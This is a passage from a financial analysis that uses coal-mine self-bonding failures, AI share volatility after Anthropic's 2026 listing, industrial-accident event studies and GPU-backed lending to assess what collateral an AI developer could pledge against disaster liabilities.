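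Large companies could also get around the tests by having a subsidiary guarantee the cleanup, because regulators looked only at the subsidiary's accounts. Squillace's *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)* quotes a February 2015 OSMRE fact sheet, which acknowledged that Peabody and Arch Coal might not qualify themselves. Their subsidiaries did, and the fact sheet called the practice fully lawful. But according to Cohn, the parents had pledged those same subsidiaries as security for their own debts, so parent and subsidiary went bankrupt together. Peabody's Wyoming mines still qualified in July 2015, nine months before the company and its subsidiaries went bankrupt (Engineering News' *Peabody’s Wyoming mines eligible for self-bonding subsidy*).

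### How much the three companies had promised

Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch in January 2016 and Peabody in April 2016. Published totals for their self-bonds range from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion.

The best-supported total for Alpha, Arch and Peabody is $2.3 billion. Cohn's breakdown gives $655 million for Alpha, $486 million for Arch and $1.2 billion for Peabody. Alpha's share is consistent with the $411 million it had in Wyoming and the more than $240 million that the Sierra Club (2016) reported for West Virginia. Insurance Journal (2016) put the total at $2.2 billion, with $1.14 billion for Peabody. Peabody's total had been $1.38 billion in March 2015, so some of the difference between these figures probably comes from their different dates.

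The $3.6 billion figure comes from a May 2016 Reuters report by Rucker and Rucinski, which cited the companies' securities filings. It is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The Sierra Club counted $3.86 billion of self-bonds nationwide at about that time. Cohn's table lists $733 million from other companies in just four western states in 2015, which leaves at most $3.1 billion for Alpha, Arch and Peabody. The Reuters figure may include other kinds of guarantee, or it may be close to a national total that someone attributed to these three companies.

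### The deals in Wyoming

In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. Alpha filed for bankruptcy without replacing it, and cited the demands from Wyoming and West Virginia among its reasons. The law required a company whose guarantee was no longer valid to replace it or stop mining and restore the land. But closing the mines would have ended the income that was supposed to pay for the cleanup, so Wyoming let Alpha keep mining.

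A regulator has to replace a self-bond when the company is heading for insolvency, but the replacement uses up cash the company needs to survive. Cohn calls this the regulator's dilemma. Once in bankruptcy, all three companies could use the threat of liquidation as leverage, because liquidation would have left the states with the bill.

The bargains that followed look poor in summary. Squillace, a law professor, lists promises of $67 million against $411 million of liabilities for Alpha, $75 million against $486 million for Arch and $127 million against $790 million for Peabody, or between 15 and 17 percent of each company's liabilities.

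Alpha's figure seems slightly wrong. GAO and WQBE's *Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan Hits a Snag* both give $61 million, which WQBE calculates as 15 percent of the $411 million. For Arch, WORC's *Arch Coal Commits to Replace Risky Self-Bonds* confirms the liability, at $486.5 million, but the $75 million appears only in Squillace's slides. Peabody's $790 million is between the $814 million of Wyoming self-bonds that Peabody reported for March 2015 and the $727 million in Cohn's table. Its $127 million also comes only from Squillace.

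Alpha, at least, was still responsible for the full cleanup after the agreement on the smaller sum. GAO explains that Wyoming received a "superpriority" claim, which would have put it ahead of other creditors for $61 million if Alpha had gone into liquidation. In return, the state agreed not to enforce the bonding rules until the reorganization was complete. If Alpha had closed before then, Wyoming would have had no such priority for the other $350 million, and GAO notes that a state in this position may recover only some of a self-bond, or none. Squillace argued that any state agreement to guarantee less than the full cost broke the 1977 act.

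### What happened to the bonds

All three companies survived in reorganized form and replaced their Wyoming self-bonds, Alpha about 17 months after the state's order. The pressure came partly from Interior Department officials, who had threatened to block the transfer of Alpha's federal mining leases, according to the Wyoming Mining Association. Arch switched to surety bonds. Peabody replaced its self-bonds with third-party insurance for more than $728 million of cleanup (K2 Radio's *Peabody to End Self-Bonds, For Now*), but kept the right to self-bond again.

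West Virginia did less well. The Sierra Club argued that the state's regulators had little choice but to approve a risky reorganization plan, because Alpha would otherwise have defaulted on everything it had promised there. Insurance Journal reported that Alpha would keep using self-bonds to cover former mine sites in the state. GAO found that West Virginia still held $140 million of self-bonds from all companies in 2017.

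These three bankruptcies do not appear to have left taxpayers paying for cleanup in Wyoming. But taxpayers bore that risk without compensation for more than a year, and they avoided the loss because creditors thought the companies were worth more operating than liquidated.

Replacing the self-bonds cost less than the companies had feared. Most large miners could apparently afford the expense, which the states had accepted years of risk to spare them. Peabody told the bankruptcy court that surety companies wanted less cash collateral than it had expected. Cloud Peak Energy, a competitor that had not gone bankrupt, replaced its own self-bonds in 2016 by posting collateral worth 15 percent of the bonds' face value. Its surety companies cut that to 5.5 percent the following year.

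GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding. It had compared coal with other mining, oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that federal rules still allowed self-bonding only for coal. The Bureau of Land Management had ended it for metals such as gold and copper in 2001, also after a series of bankruptcies. The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation.

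The law has not changed. In August 2016, OSMRE (2016) advised states to be cautious about allowing any company to self-bond, but it withdrew the advice in October 2017. A bill to abolish the practice went to a House committee in April 2024 and got no further. As of February 2026, GAO had found no similar bill in the current Congress. Some states have acted on their own. Virginia, for example, no longer accepts self-bonds.

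In the four western states that Cohn examined, the amount outstanding still fell from $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in early 2018. Much of what remained came from electricity companies with good credit ratings, which sell power to households and depend less on the price of coal.

### What a similar promise from an AI developer would be worth

A frontier AI developer that had just raised tens of billions of dollars could probably pass a net-worth test like the one used for coal companies, but passing would be a poor guide to its finances after a disaster. Much of its market value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster could wipe those out much faster than cheap natural gas wiped out Peabody's.

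Wyoming had time to bargain because coal declined over several years and the mines kept earning money during the bankruptcies. Engineers could also estimate the cost of regrading a pit. A victims' fund, by contrast, might have to collect within weeks of an accident, for an amount nobody had estimated.

Wyoming's solution is also mostly unavailable for AI developers. Surety companies were willing to take over the coal companies' promises, but insurers offer AI developers very little cover compared with the possible claims. A regulator that accepted a developer's promise in a good year, planning to swap it for something safer if trouble came, might find nobody willing to sell the replacement.

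It would face Cohn's dilemma too. The developer can most easily obey an order to deposit $10 billion when it has plenty of cash, which is when the order seems least necessary. If the regulator waits for signs of weakness, the order could cause the failure it was meant to guard against.

Some promises to pay are better than others, as the example of the electricity companies suggests. Google DeepMind's parent company has a large advertising business and might survive an accident that would ruin a developer with no other income. That helps a beneficiary only if the parent company signs the promise. Arch and Peabody signed through subsidiaries that looked healthy on their own. Regulators accepted those promises, and a regulator could make the same mistake with an AI company by accepting a guarantee from whichever part of the group had the best accounts.

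### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, so their market price now shows how the value of a developer's pledged shares would have changed from day to day. The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*) and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

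The next week, the shares fell below the offer price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) puts the low at $73.85 and reports a 15.9 percent rise on the following Monday. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the price reached a record $124.17 on December 4 and had dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning.

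Suppose Anthropic had pledged $10 billion of shares at the opening price, or about 90 million of them.

| Time | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, open | $111.50 | $10.0 billion |
| November 19, close | about $97 | $8.7 billion |
| Low in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | $6.6 billion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $9.5 billion |
| December 4, high | $124.17 | $11.1 billion |
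| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $10.3 billion |

The pledge would have lost a third of its value in little more than a week and regained all of it by December 4. That morning, it would have lost almost $900 million in the first 17 minutes of trading. Anthropic did not fail, cause a disaster or break a safety commitment in this period, so a beneficiary would have had to accept swings of this size in ordinary trading.

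Newly listed shares are often unusually volatile, and two weeks is too short a period to estimate annual volatility. Still, the 60 percent annual volatility assumed earlier for AI-sector shares implies a typical daily move of just under 4 percent. The figure for a single developer's shares may well be higher. With a volatility of 100 percent and a correlation of 0.9, the formula for value at call gives 8 percent of the starting price. Even that is optimistic, because shares often become worthless in bankruptcy and the formula never gives a price of zero.

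A beneficiary that accepted shares at the offer price could also find them worth less a year later. Terrats notes that 11 of the 15 largest American listings since 2006 were trading below their offer price after a year.

### Cash already raised and cash still to be raised

A developer that says its investors stand behind it could mean that they have already provided money for claims, or that it expects to ask them for money when a claim arrives. OpenAI's reported plan for self-insurance was to use money that investors had already provided. Such money is safe for victims only once it has left the developer's control.

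A promise to raise money later is another form of self-bond. A developer that investors value at $300 billion can raise $10 billion by selling them about 3 percent of the company. If a scandal cuts its value to $30 billion, it has to sell 25 percent to raise the same sum, which is painful but possible.

Suppose the business is worth $30 billion after a disaster and owes victims $60 billion. Investors who put in another $10 billion would own shares in a company with $40 billion of assets and $60 billion of claims against it. Their money would go to the victims and their shares would be worthless, so they would refuse. Economists call this debt overhang. A lender might still provide the money in return for first claim on the company's assets, but the lender would then rank ahead of the victims.

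Investors could instead sign a binding commitment in advance to pay when the beneficiary demands payment. That would be worth much more than the developer's hope of selling shares later, provided that the investors could still pay after a crash in AI shares and the contract did not let them withdraw after a disaster.

A simpler option for a developer with highly valued shares is to sell $10 billion of new shares while investors want them and deposit the proceeds with a custodian, instead of pledging those shares as collateral. If the developer went bankrupt, the deposit would still contain $10 billion, whereas the pledged shares would probably be worth nothing.

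## Shares in other AI companies

A developer could also pledge shares in another AI company. For example, Anthropic might offer shares in a chipmaker. A rule that excluded only the developer's own securities would allow this, since neither company controls the other. How far the shares would fall along with the developer depends on how the companies are connected.

### How trouble spreads between companies

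Chipmakers, cloud companies and developers all rely on customers continuing to pay for AI. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Hepp (2026) points to two events in July 2026 that could weaken demand. A Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American systems, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Either could reduce the revenue of every developer that charges for access.

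The spending plans of the five largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) depend on the same forecast of demand. These companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend roughly twice that in 2026. They had also signed about $675 billion of leases that had not yet started. If they cut their planned spending, chipmakers would lose orders.

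Invezz's *Yes, the AI boom has a balance sheet problem* (2025) describes circular financing among Oracle, Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In a simple version, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then has $10 billion of sales and a $10 billion stake. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and the developer's orders for the next year.

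A current example of such a chain is the $35 billion debt deal that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June 2026 for the chips Anthropic leases. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt, and Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees most of it. If Anthropic had pledged Broadcom shares to a victims' fund and then stopped paying its lease, Broadcom could owe the lenders billions of dollars just after losing a large customer, and the lenders' used chips could compete with its new ones. The fund would then hold shares in a company that Anthropic's failure had damaged, which is close to specific wrong-way risk even though neither company owns the other.

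Nvidia has made a similar commitment. In September 2025, it agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, through early 2032. If a developer that rents from CoreWeave goes bankrupt, Nvidia may bear part of the loss.

Two companies that never trade with each other can still share lenders. Hepp estimates that private-credit funds, which lend directly to companies, have provided roughly $200 billion for AI infrastructure. A fund that loses money on one developer's data center may refuse to refinance another's. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, examined this borrowing in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports their warning that it ties the cloud companies more closely to investors outside the banking system,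 including insurers.

Borrowing can also amplify a change in investors' confidence. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), the working paper behind Hepp's article, describes a loop in which long-term purchase commitments raise company valuations, higher valuations let companies borrow more, and the borrowed money pays for more infrastructure. If investors start to doubt the commitments, the loop reverses, so valuations fall and companies can borrow less to build infrastructure.

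After an AI disaster, new regulation could hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. A government that suspended one developer's models might also suspend similar models from other developers until it understood the cause. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a catastrophe large enough to trigger insurance-like payouts would likely also cause AI share prices to fall sharply.

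### When a rival gains

One developer's failure can also help its competitors. *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses* (Hunsader, Javine and Dickens, 2012) calls this the competitive effect and contrasts it with contagion, in which bad news for one company also hurts its competitors.

Suppose five developers have equal revenue and one of them fails. If its customers all move to the other four, each survivor's revenue rises by 25 percent. If the failure also leads customers to cut total spending by a fifth, the survivors share 80 percent of the old total, and each earns what it did before. If total spending falls by half, each survivor's revenue falls by 37.5 percent.

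Let s be the failed developer's share of the market and d the fraction of total spending that disappears. A survivor's revenue is then multiplied by

(1 − d) / (1 − s)

so rivals lose revenue only if d is greater than s. A developer that borrows too much and collapses may leave demand almost intact. A disaster that makes customers distrust AI could easily push d above s, especially if the developer responsible was small.

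A chipmaker that supplies all five developers has less protection, because its sales depend on total spending and so fall by roughly d. The failed customer may also owe it money. If only one developer fails, a rival's shares are therefore likely to be better collateral than a supplier's. The calculation is only a starting point, because customers won't divide evenly among the survivors and share prices depend on profits many years ahead.

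### Evidence from three industrial accidents

Researchers have measured both effects with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use that to predict the return around an event, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979, most of the stock-market damage fell on the plant's owner, General Public Utilities. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared the company with 17 utilities that ran nuclear plants and 28 that had none, using weekly returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident. The abnormal returns of the other utilities, nuclear or not, added up to roughly zero, while those of General Public Utilities added up to −121.6 percent after a year. (The total can fall below −100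 percent because it is a sum of weekly returns.) Even this drop was not statistically significant when the study allowed for changes in how the shares moved with the market. The company's weekly swings had become more than four times as large, which makes an average return hard to measure.

The typical weekly move in the other utilities' shares rose from about 1 percent to 2 percent in both groups. A beneficiary that had based its haircut on pre-accident volatility would have had far too small a margin afterward, even though the shares had not lost value on average.

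Other researchers found that the damage spread further. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, used daily returns and found losses among American utilities, particularly those committed to nuclear power. Hill and Schneeweis used monthly returns and found significant losses only for nuclear utilities. (Both results are as summarized by Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster*.) This evidence makes contagion to other nuclear companies plausible, but the effect was small enough that the choice of method could hide it.

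Part of the harm came later. According to *Investor perceptions of nuclear power*, nuclear utilities lost value relative to other utilities at three points between 1978 and 1982. One was the summer of 1980, when investors realized that a similar accident could cost more than $1 billion to clean up and that insurance would not cover all of that. Frontier AI developers have already disclosed a similar gap in their insurance, but an accident could make investors take it more seriously.

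The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. Hunsader and colleagues studied 180 oil and gas companies around six dates, adjusting for movements in the stock market and the price of oil. They found no significant reaction in the first two days, when nobody knew how large the spill would be. The government's ban on deepwater drilling, announced on May 28, lowered the value of exploration and equipment companies, and those that worked in the Gulf lost more. News about insurance, whose price had risen by 15 to 50 percent, hurt pipeline and storage companies. They concluded that contagion outweighed the competitive effect.

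Sabet, Cam and Heaney (2012) also found that the drilling ban hurt companies well beyond the rig's operator, BP, and its contractors. *Do Peers Get Punished* (Koda, 2016), published in a student journal, found that BP's direct competitors had negative abnormal returns after the spill. However, *The market's reaction to unexpected, catastrophic events* found that oil and gas shares did not all react alike. These studies measure reactions to particular announcements, so they don't show how long the losses lasted.

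A beneficiary that held a competitor's shares as collateral would have avoided the drop that followed the ban if it had sold them in the first week, but not if it had to wait for a court judgment before selling.

The competitive effect was clearest after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Over the first two trading days, a global index of nuclear companies lost almost 13 percent, while an index of clean energy companies gained more than 9 percent. Ferstl and colleagues studied nuclear utilities and alternative energy companies in France, Germany, Japan and the United States, adjusting for company size and other factors that affect returns. In the first week, nuclear shares had significant negative abnormal returns in every country except the United States. Alternative energy shares rose in France and Germany, but the final samples included only one alternative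 energy company in France and eight in Germany.

Expectations about policy probably explain much of the difference between countries. Germany announced on March 14 that it would reconsider nuclear power, and the researchers suggest that the strong reactions in France, Germany and Japan reflected possible policy changes like this one. American utilities had suffered after Chernobyl in 1986, so distance alone had not protected them.

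The companies that gained after Fukushima sold a substitute for nuclear power. A rival AI developer sells much the same technology as the developer that caused the accident, so it would be more like another nuclear utility. It might still gain if investors blamed the accident on one firm's carelessness, but a beneficiary can't rely on that.

These studies are only a rough guide to J, the extra fall in a disaster. The worked example assumed AI shares would fall by a further half, much more than the nuclear index lost in two days. However, many nuclear utilities had steady income from other power stations, and AI share prices depend far more on expected growth than theirs did.

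### AI shares in the autumn of 2026

On November 5, 2026, AI shares dropped sharply without any accident, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5 percent. The Democratic Party had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared tighter regulation and delays to data centers, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026).

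| Shares | Change on November 5 |
|---|---|
| AMD, a chipmaker | −17% |
| Nebius, which rents out AI computing | −15% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −12% |
| CoreWeave | −10% |
| Nvidia | −9% |
| Microsoft | −3.6% |
| Alphabet and Amazon | −2.2% each |

The large cloud companies, which have other sources of income, lost much less than specialist firms. Lenders also became more worried about CoreWeave, and the annual price of five-year insurance against its default rose to a record 12.7 percent of the amount insured. If lenders expected to recover 40 percent after a default, that price would imply about a 21 percent chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

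Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the chip index fell by 15.4 percent in October and 11.7 percent in November, a combined loss of just over a quarter. A developer that had pledged $10 billion at the end of September in shares that tracked the index would have had to add about $2.5 billion by the end of November to restore the pledge to its original value. If it had pledged $10 billion of these shares at the June 22 peak, they would have been worth $6.5 billion by then. The index was still 33 percent higher than at the start of the year.

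Some of the November movement was specific to Nvidia, whose shares lost 25 percent over the month while Broadcom's lost less than 1 percent. On November 23, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose 31 percent. Other chip shares also rose sharply, but they lost most of the gain the next day (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). Holding shares in several chipmakers would have reduced this company-specific risk, though Nvidia is large enough to move the whole group.

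Anthropic's shares sometimes moved with the chipmakers' shares. On November 24, the chip index was down 6.2 percent during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体股跌幅扩大* (2026), and the newspaper reported that Anthropic fell 8.5 percent that day. But Anthropic reached a record price on the morning of December 4, when the chip index lost 6.4 percent. Two weeks of prices are too little data to establish either the correlation or the volatility, and no developer failed on any of these days.

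### Why lenders would lose less than shareholders

Hepp's stress test estimates that in a much larger fall, AI-linked shares would lose about $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value, but lenders would lose about $60 billion to $140 billion. The credit loss would be at most 1.4 percent of the share loss. Hepp presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

The gap arises because lenders rank ahead of shareholders. If a company worth $100 billion owes $10 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $90 billion. If the company's value falls to $40 billion, that stake falls to $30 billion, a loss of two-thirds, but the company is still worth four times what it owes. The lenders lose money only if its value falls below $10 billion or it runs out of cash. The owner of a data center can likewise keep making debt payments through a stock-market crash if the tenant keeps paying rent.

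Hepp counts about $1.07 trillion of debt. This consists of $520 billion of unsecured bonds from the large cloud companies, $250 billion of loans to data centers and other projects, $60 billion of securities backed by infrastructure, $35 billion of loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets, and the private-credit estimate. The projected loss would be 6 to 13 percent of the total. Private-credit funds and other holders of junior debt, which absorbs losses before senior debt does, would bear most of it.

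Senior bonds from a strong cloud company are therefore much better collateral for a beneficiary than the company's shares. The bonds can still lose market value without a default. If buyers demand an extra two percentage points of yield on a bond that pays 5 percent and has five years left, its price falls by about 8 percent. To raise $10 billion at that price, a beneficiary would need about $10.9 billion of bonds, compared with the $30 billion of AI shares in the earlier example.

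Something similar happened after Three Mile Island. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, found that investors demanded higher returns on electric utilities' bonds, and that the increase was greater for companies with nuclear plants. Higher required returns lower a bond's price. A beneficiary holding these bonds as collateral might have ignored the drop if it could wait for repayment, but would have had to sell at the lower price if it needed to pay victims immediately.

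Senior debt has other limits as collateral. An Alphabet bond would be a poor choice for Google DeepMind because Alphabet owns DeepMind. Loans to specialist computing companies depend more directly on AI demand, and they seldom trade. Hepp expects funds to recognize losses on such loans gradually, so their reported value could stay high for months after a buyer would have offered much less. In a boom, AI shares can deter a breach better than even good bonds, because a bond's repayment doesn't grow with AI profits.

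### Whether a broad stock index is safe enough

A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, spreads the risk across the economy. But the index weights companies by market value, so a boom in AI shares increases their weight. If AI companies make up 20 percent of an index and their shares triple while other shares stay flat, their weight rises to 43 percent. A pledge that looked diversified when the developer signed it could then depend heavily on AI just before a crash.

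There is no single correct figure for AI's weight in the S&P 500, because some companies, such as Alphabet with its advertising business, are only partly AI companies. Price movements give a rough estimate. On December 4, the chip index lost 6.4 percent, the S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, lost 0.3 percent (Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The S&P 500 therefore moved like a portfolio with about a fifth in chip shares and the rest in smaller companies. One day's figures can't establish a stable relationship, and AI's actual weight could be well above a fifth, since the large cloud companies tend to fall less than chipmakers.

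The pattern was similar over a longer period. Between October 16 and December 4, the S&P 500 fell by 4.9 percent. The Nasdaq 100, which contains more large technology companies, fell by 8 percent, and the Russell 2000 rose by 1.7 percent. The October 16 closing prices are from *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026).

The table shows what the index would be worth at the call if AI shares kept 33 percent of their value, as in the earlier example. Each cell also gives the amount a developer would have to pledge for the beneficiary to recover $10 billion. The weights are assumptions.

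| AI's weight in the index | Other shares unchanged | Other shares fall by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% kept, $11.5 billion | 79% kept, $12.7 billion |
| 40% | 73% kept, $13.7 billion | 67% kept, $14.9 billion |
| 60% | 60% kept, $16.7 billion | 56% kept, $17.9 billion |

Even if AI companies made up 60 percent of the index, the developer would have to pledge much less of it than of AI shares alone. But the earlier estimate that a broad index keeps 82 percent of its value looks optimistic for an index that is 40 percent AI. A standard 15 percent haircut would be too small in every case in the table except the top left.

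An index that excludes AI companies would remove the most direct exposure, but it would not protect against a disaster that damaged the wider economy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and businesses stopped operating as a result. It cites as a precedent the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 11, 2001, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. In such a crisis, shares in banks, builders and airlines could also fall, even if those companies had never bought an AI product.

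## Chips and computing capacity

One clear advantage of chips over a developer's own shares is that another company can keep using them after the developer fails. A beneficiary that seized a hundred thousand working chips could earn money from them the next day if it had a site with power, staff to run them and a customer for the computing. Lenders have made large loans against AI chips since 2023, and their contracts show how much they trust the chips as collateral.

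### How a chip-backed loan works

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has the longest price record. The typical borrower is a neocloud, a specialist company that buys chips and rents them to AI developers and other customers. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud.

The borrower sets up a separate company to own the chips, which keeps them out of reach of the borrower's other creditors in a bankruptcy. The lender appraises the chips and lends a fraction of their value, called the advance rate (an advance rate of 70 percent is a haircut of 30 percent). The borrower repays in installments over a few years, because the chips lose value as faster ones appear. It also assigns its customer contracts to the separate company, so the customers' payments go toward the loan first. If the loan payments stop,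 the lender can seize the chips and sell them, or rent them out until it has its money back.

For the loan to stay fully secured, repayments must keep the balance below the falling resale value of the chips. Suppose a lender advances $7 billion against $10 billion of new chips, and the borrower repays it in equal parts over five years. The chips lose 20 percent of their value each year, and a hurried sale brings 40 percent less than the normal price.

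| Years after the loan | Still owed | Chips at the normal price | Chips in a hurried sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 1 | $5.6 billion | $8.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 2 | $4.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 3 | $2.8 billion | $5.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 4 | $1.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.5 billion |

At the normal price the chips always cover the debt. In a hurried sale they cover it only from the third year.

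A regulator or victims' fund could not use this method, because the harm a developer might cause does not shrink by a set amount each year. If the claim stayed at $7 billion, the same chips would be worth less than the claim after about 19 months, even at the normal price. The developer would have to add about $2 billion of new chips every year to keep the pledge worth $10 billion.

The appraisal is also less reliable than it sounds. CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six years and its competitor Nebius over four, according to *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a Data Gravity analysis on the website of the venture capital firm Wing. If both depreciate them evenly to zero, a three-year-old chip is worth half its cost in CoreWeave's accounts and a quarter in Nebius's. When Nvidia proposed a very large financing plan that relied on the value of its chips, banks and investors valued them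 lower than Nvidia did, according to *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star.

### Lending against the chips or against the customer

CoreWeave's loans show lenders gradually relying less on the hardware as collateral. In August 2023, CoreWeave, then a young company that had started out mining cryptocurrency, borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. The reported advance rate was about 70 percent, which implies that the H100 servers were worth more than $3 billion. Even this first loan was secured by customer contracts as well as the chips. The customers had agreed to pay whether or not they used the capacity, and their payments were enough to repay the loan before the chips became obsolete.

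Later loans set separate interest rates for different customers. The table shows rates in percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, except where it shows the total rate.

| Date | What the lenders could rely on | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | H100 servers and customer contracts | 11–14% in total |
| May 2025 | CoreWeave's unsecured promise | 9.25% in total |
| March 2026 | Chips and a contract with one large cloud company | SOFR + 2.25 |
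| By September 2026 | Chips and contracts with two customers that had weaker credit ratings | SOFR + 4.5 |
| By September 2026 | Chips and three-year contracts, with the option of finding new customers later | SOFR + 5.5 |

The hardware was much the same throughout 2026, yet the interest rate varied by 3.25 percentage points, or $32.5 million a year on a $1 billion loan. Data Gravity concludes that the market prices these loans on the customer and the length of the contract, and gives little weight to what the chips would sell for. The comparison is imperfect because the loans also differ in date and contract length, but the text of the newest agreement supports the conclusion. It mentions GPUs dozens of times but never uses the words "appraisal", "loan-to-value" or "advance rate", or "liquidation" in the sense of an orderly sale. It values the chips at depreciated cost and does not require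 anyone to check that figure against a market price.

Investors without such contracts ask for much higher returns. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, November 2026) reported that CoreWeave paid about 7 percent interest on 96 percent of its debt, while buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15 to 16 percent.

A frontier AI developer is usually the customer in these deals, and its promise to pay rent makes the neocloud's chips good collateral. If the developer instead buys chips for its own use and pledges them, no outside customer has agreed to rent them. The beneficiary then gets only the hardware, and CoreWeave's lenders have learned to avoid relying on hardware alone. The developer could also assign the payments it receives from users of its models, but those would stop if it went out of business or a government shut the models down.

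The closest example of a developer pledging its own chips is a $5 billion debt deal that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed in June 2025. According to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026), if xAI defaults, its lenders can take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered the loan. They might not want to, because the cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the engineers who know its quirks have stayed, neither of which the lenders control.

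### What chips have earned in rent

Until late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its newer and more efficient Blackwell chips. They did fall for two years. The price of a one-year contract dropped from roughly $3 an hour per chip in the second half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. But it then rose by almost 40 percent, to $2.35 in March 2026, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found providers sold out of H100s and some customers renewing two- or three-year-old contracts at the original price. (The firm also sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it has a commercial interest in this market, though it had recorded the earlier decline too.)

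The price table in SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts most one-year H100 contracts between $2.10 and $2.70 in April 2026, with a midpoint of $2.40. By then, H100 prices had recovered more than half of their decline since 2023, even though the chips were almost three years older.

Prices after April come from other trackers, which do not measure the same thing. Ornn, a trading platform for computing, put the H100 rental price at $3.28 an hour on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals was $2.74 on October 16, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53, 29 percent higher. The index had risen 4.6 percent in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.62 in mid-September,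 little more than a week after Ornn's $3.28.

Two series from the same firm can diverge as well. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year contract prices rose by almost 40 percent, while SemiAnalysis' composite index, which covers several kinds of rental, slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite had already fallen 57 percent from late 2023, compared with 43 percent for one-year contracts. A pledge agreement that tied top-ups to "the H100 price" could therefore require billions of dollars more under one index than under another.

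By the end of November 2026, the shortage seemed to be easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more capacity than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

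*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that chip rents still rose over 2026 as a whole, while AI shares sold off and the price of using AI models plunged. This is reassuring for anyone holding chips as collateral, because it means chip values do not simply follow AI shares. But rents rose because chips were scarce. No large developer failed in those months, so they provide little evidence of how closely chip values would track a developer's credit at a margin call, when that correlation matters.

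### From rents to resale prices

A beneficiary that sells chips needs to know their resale price, which can fall faster than the rent. Someone who buys a used chip gets what it will earn after the costs of power, housing and repairs. Ignoring interest, its value is

V = h · n · (r − m)

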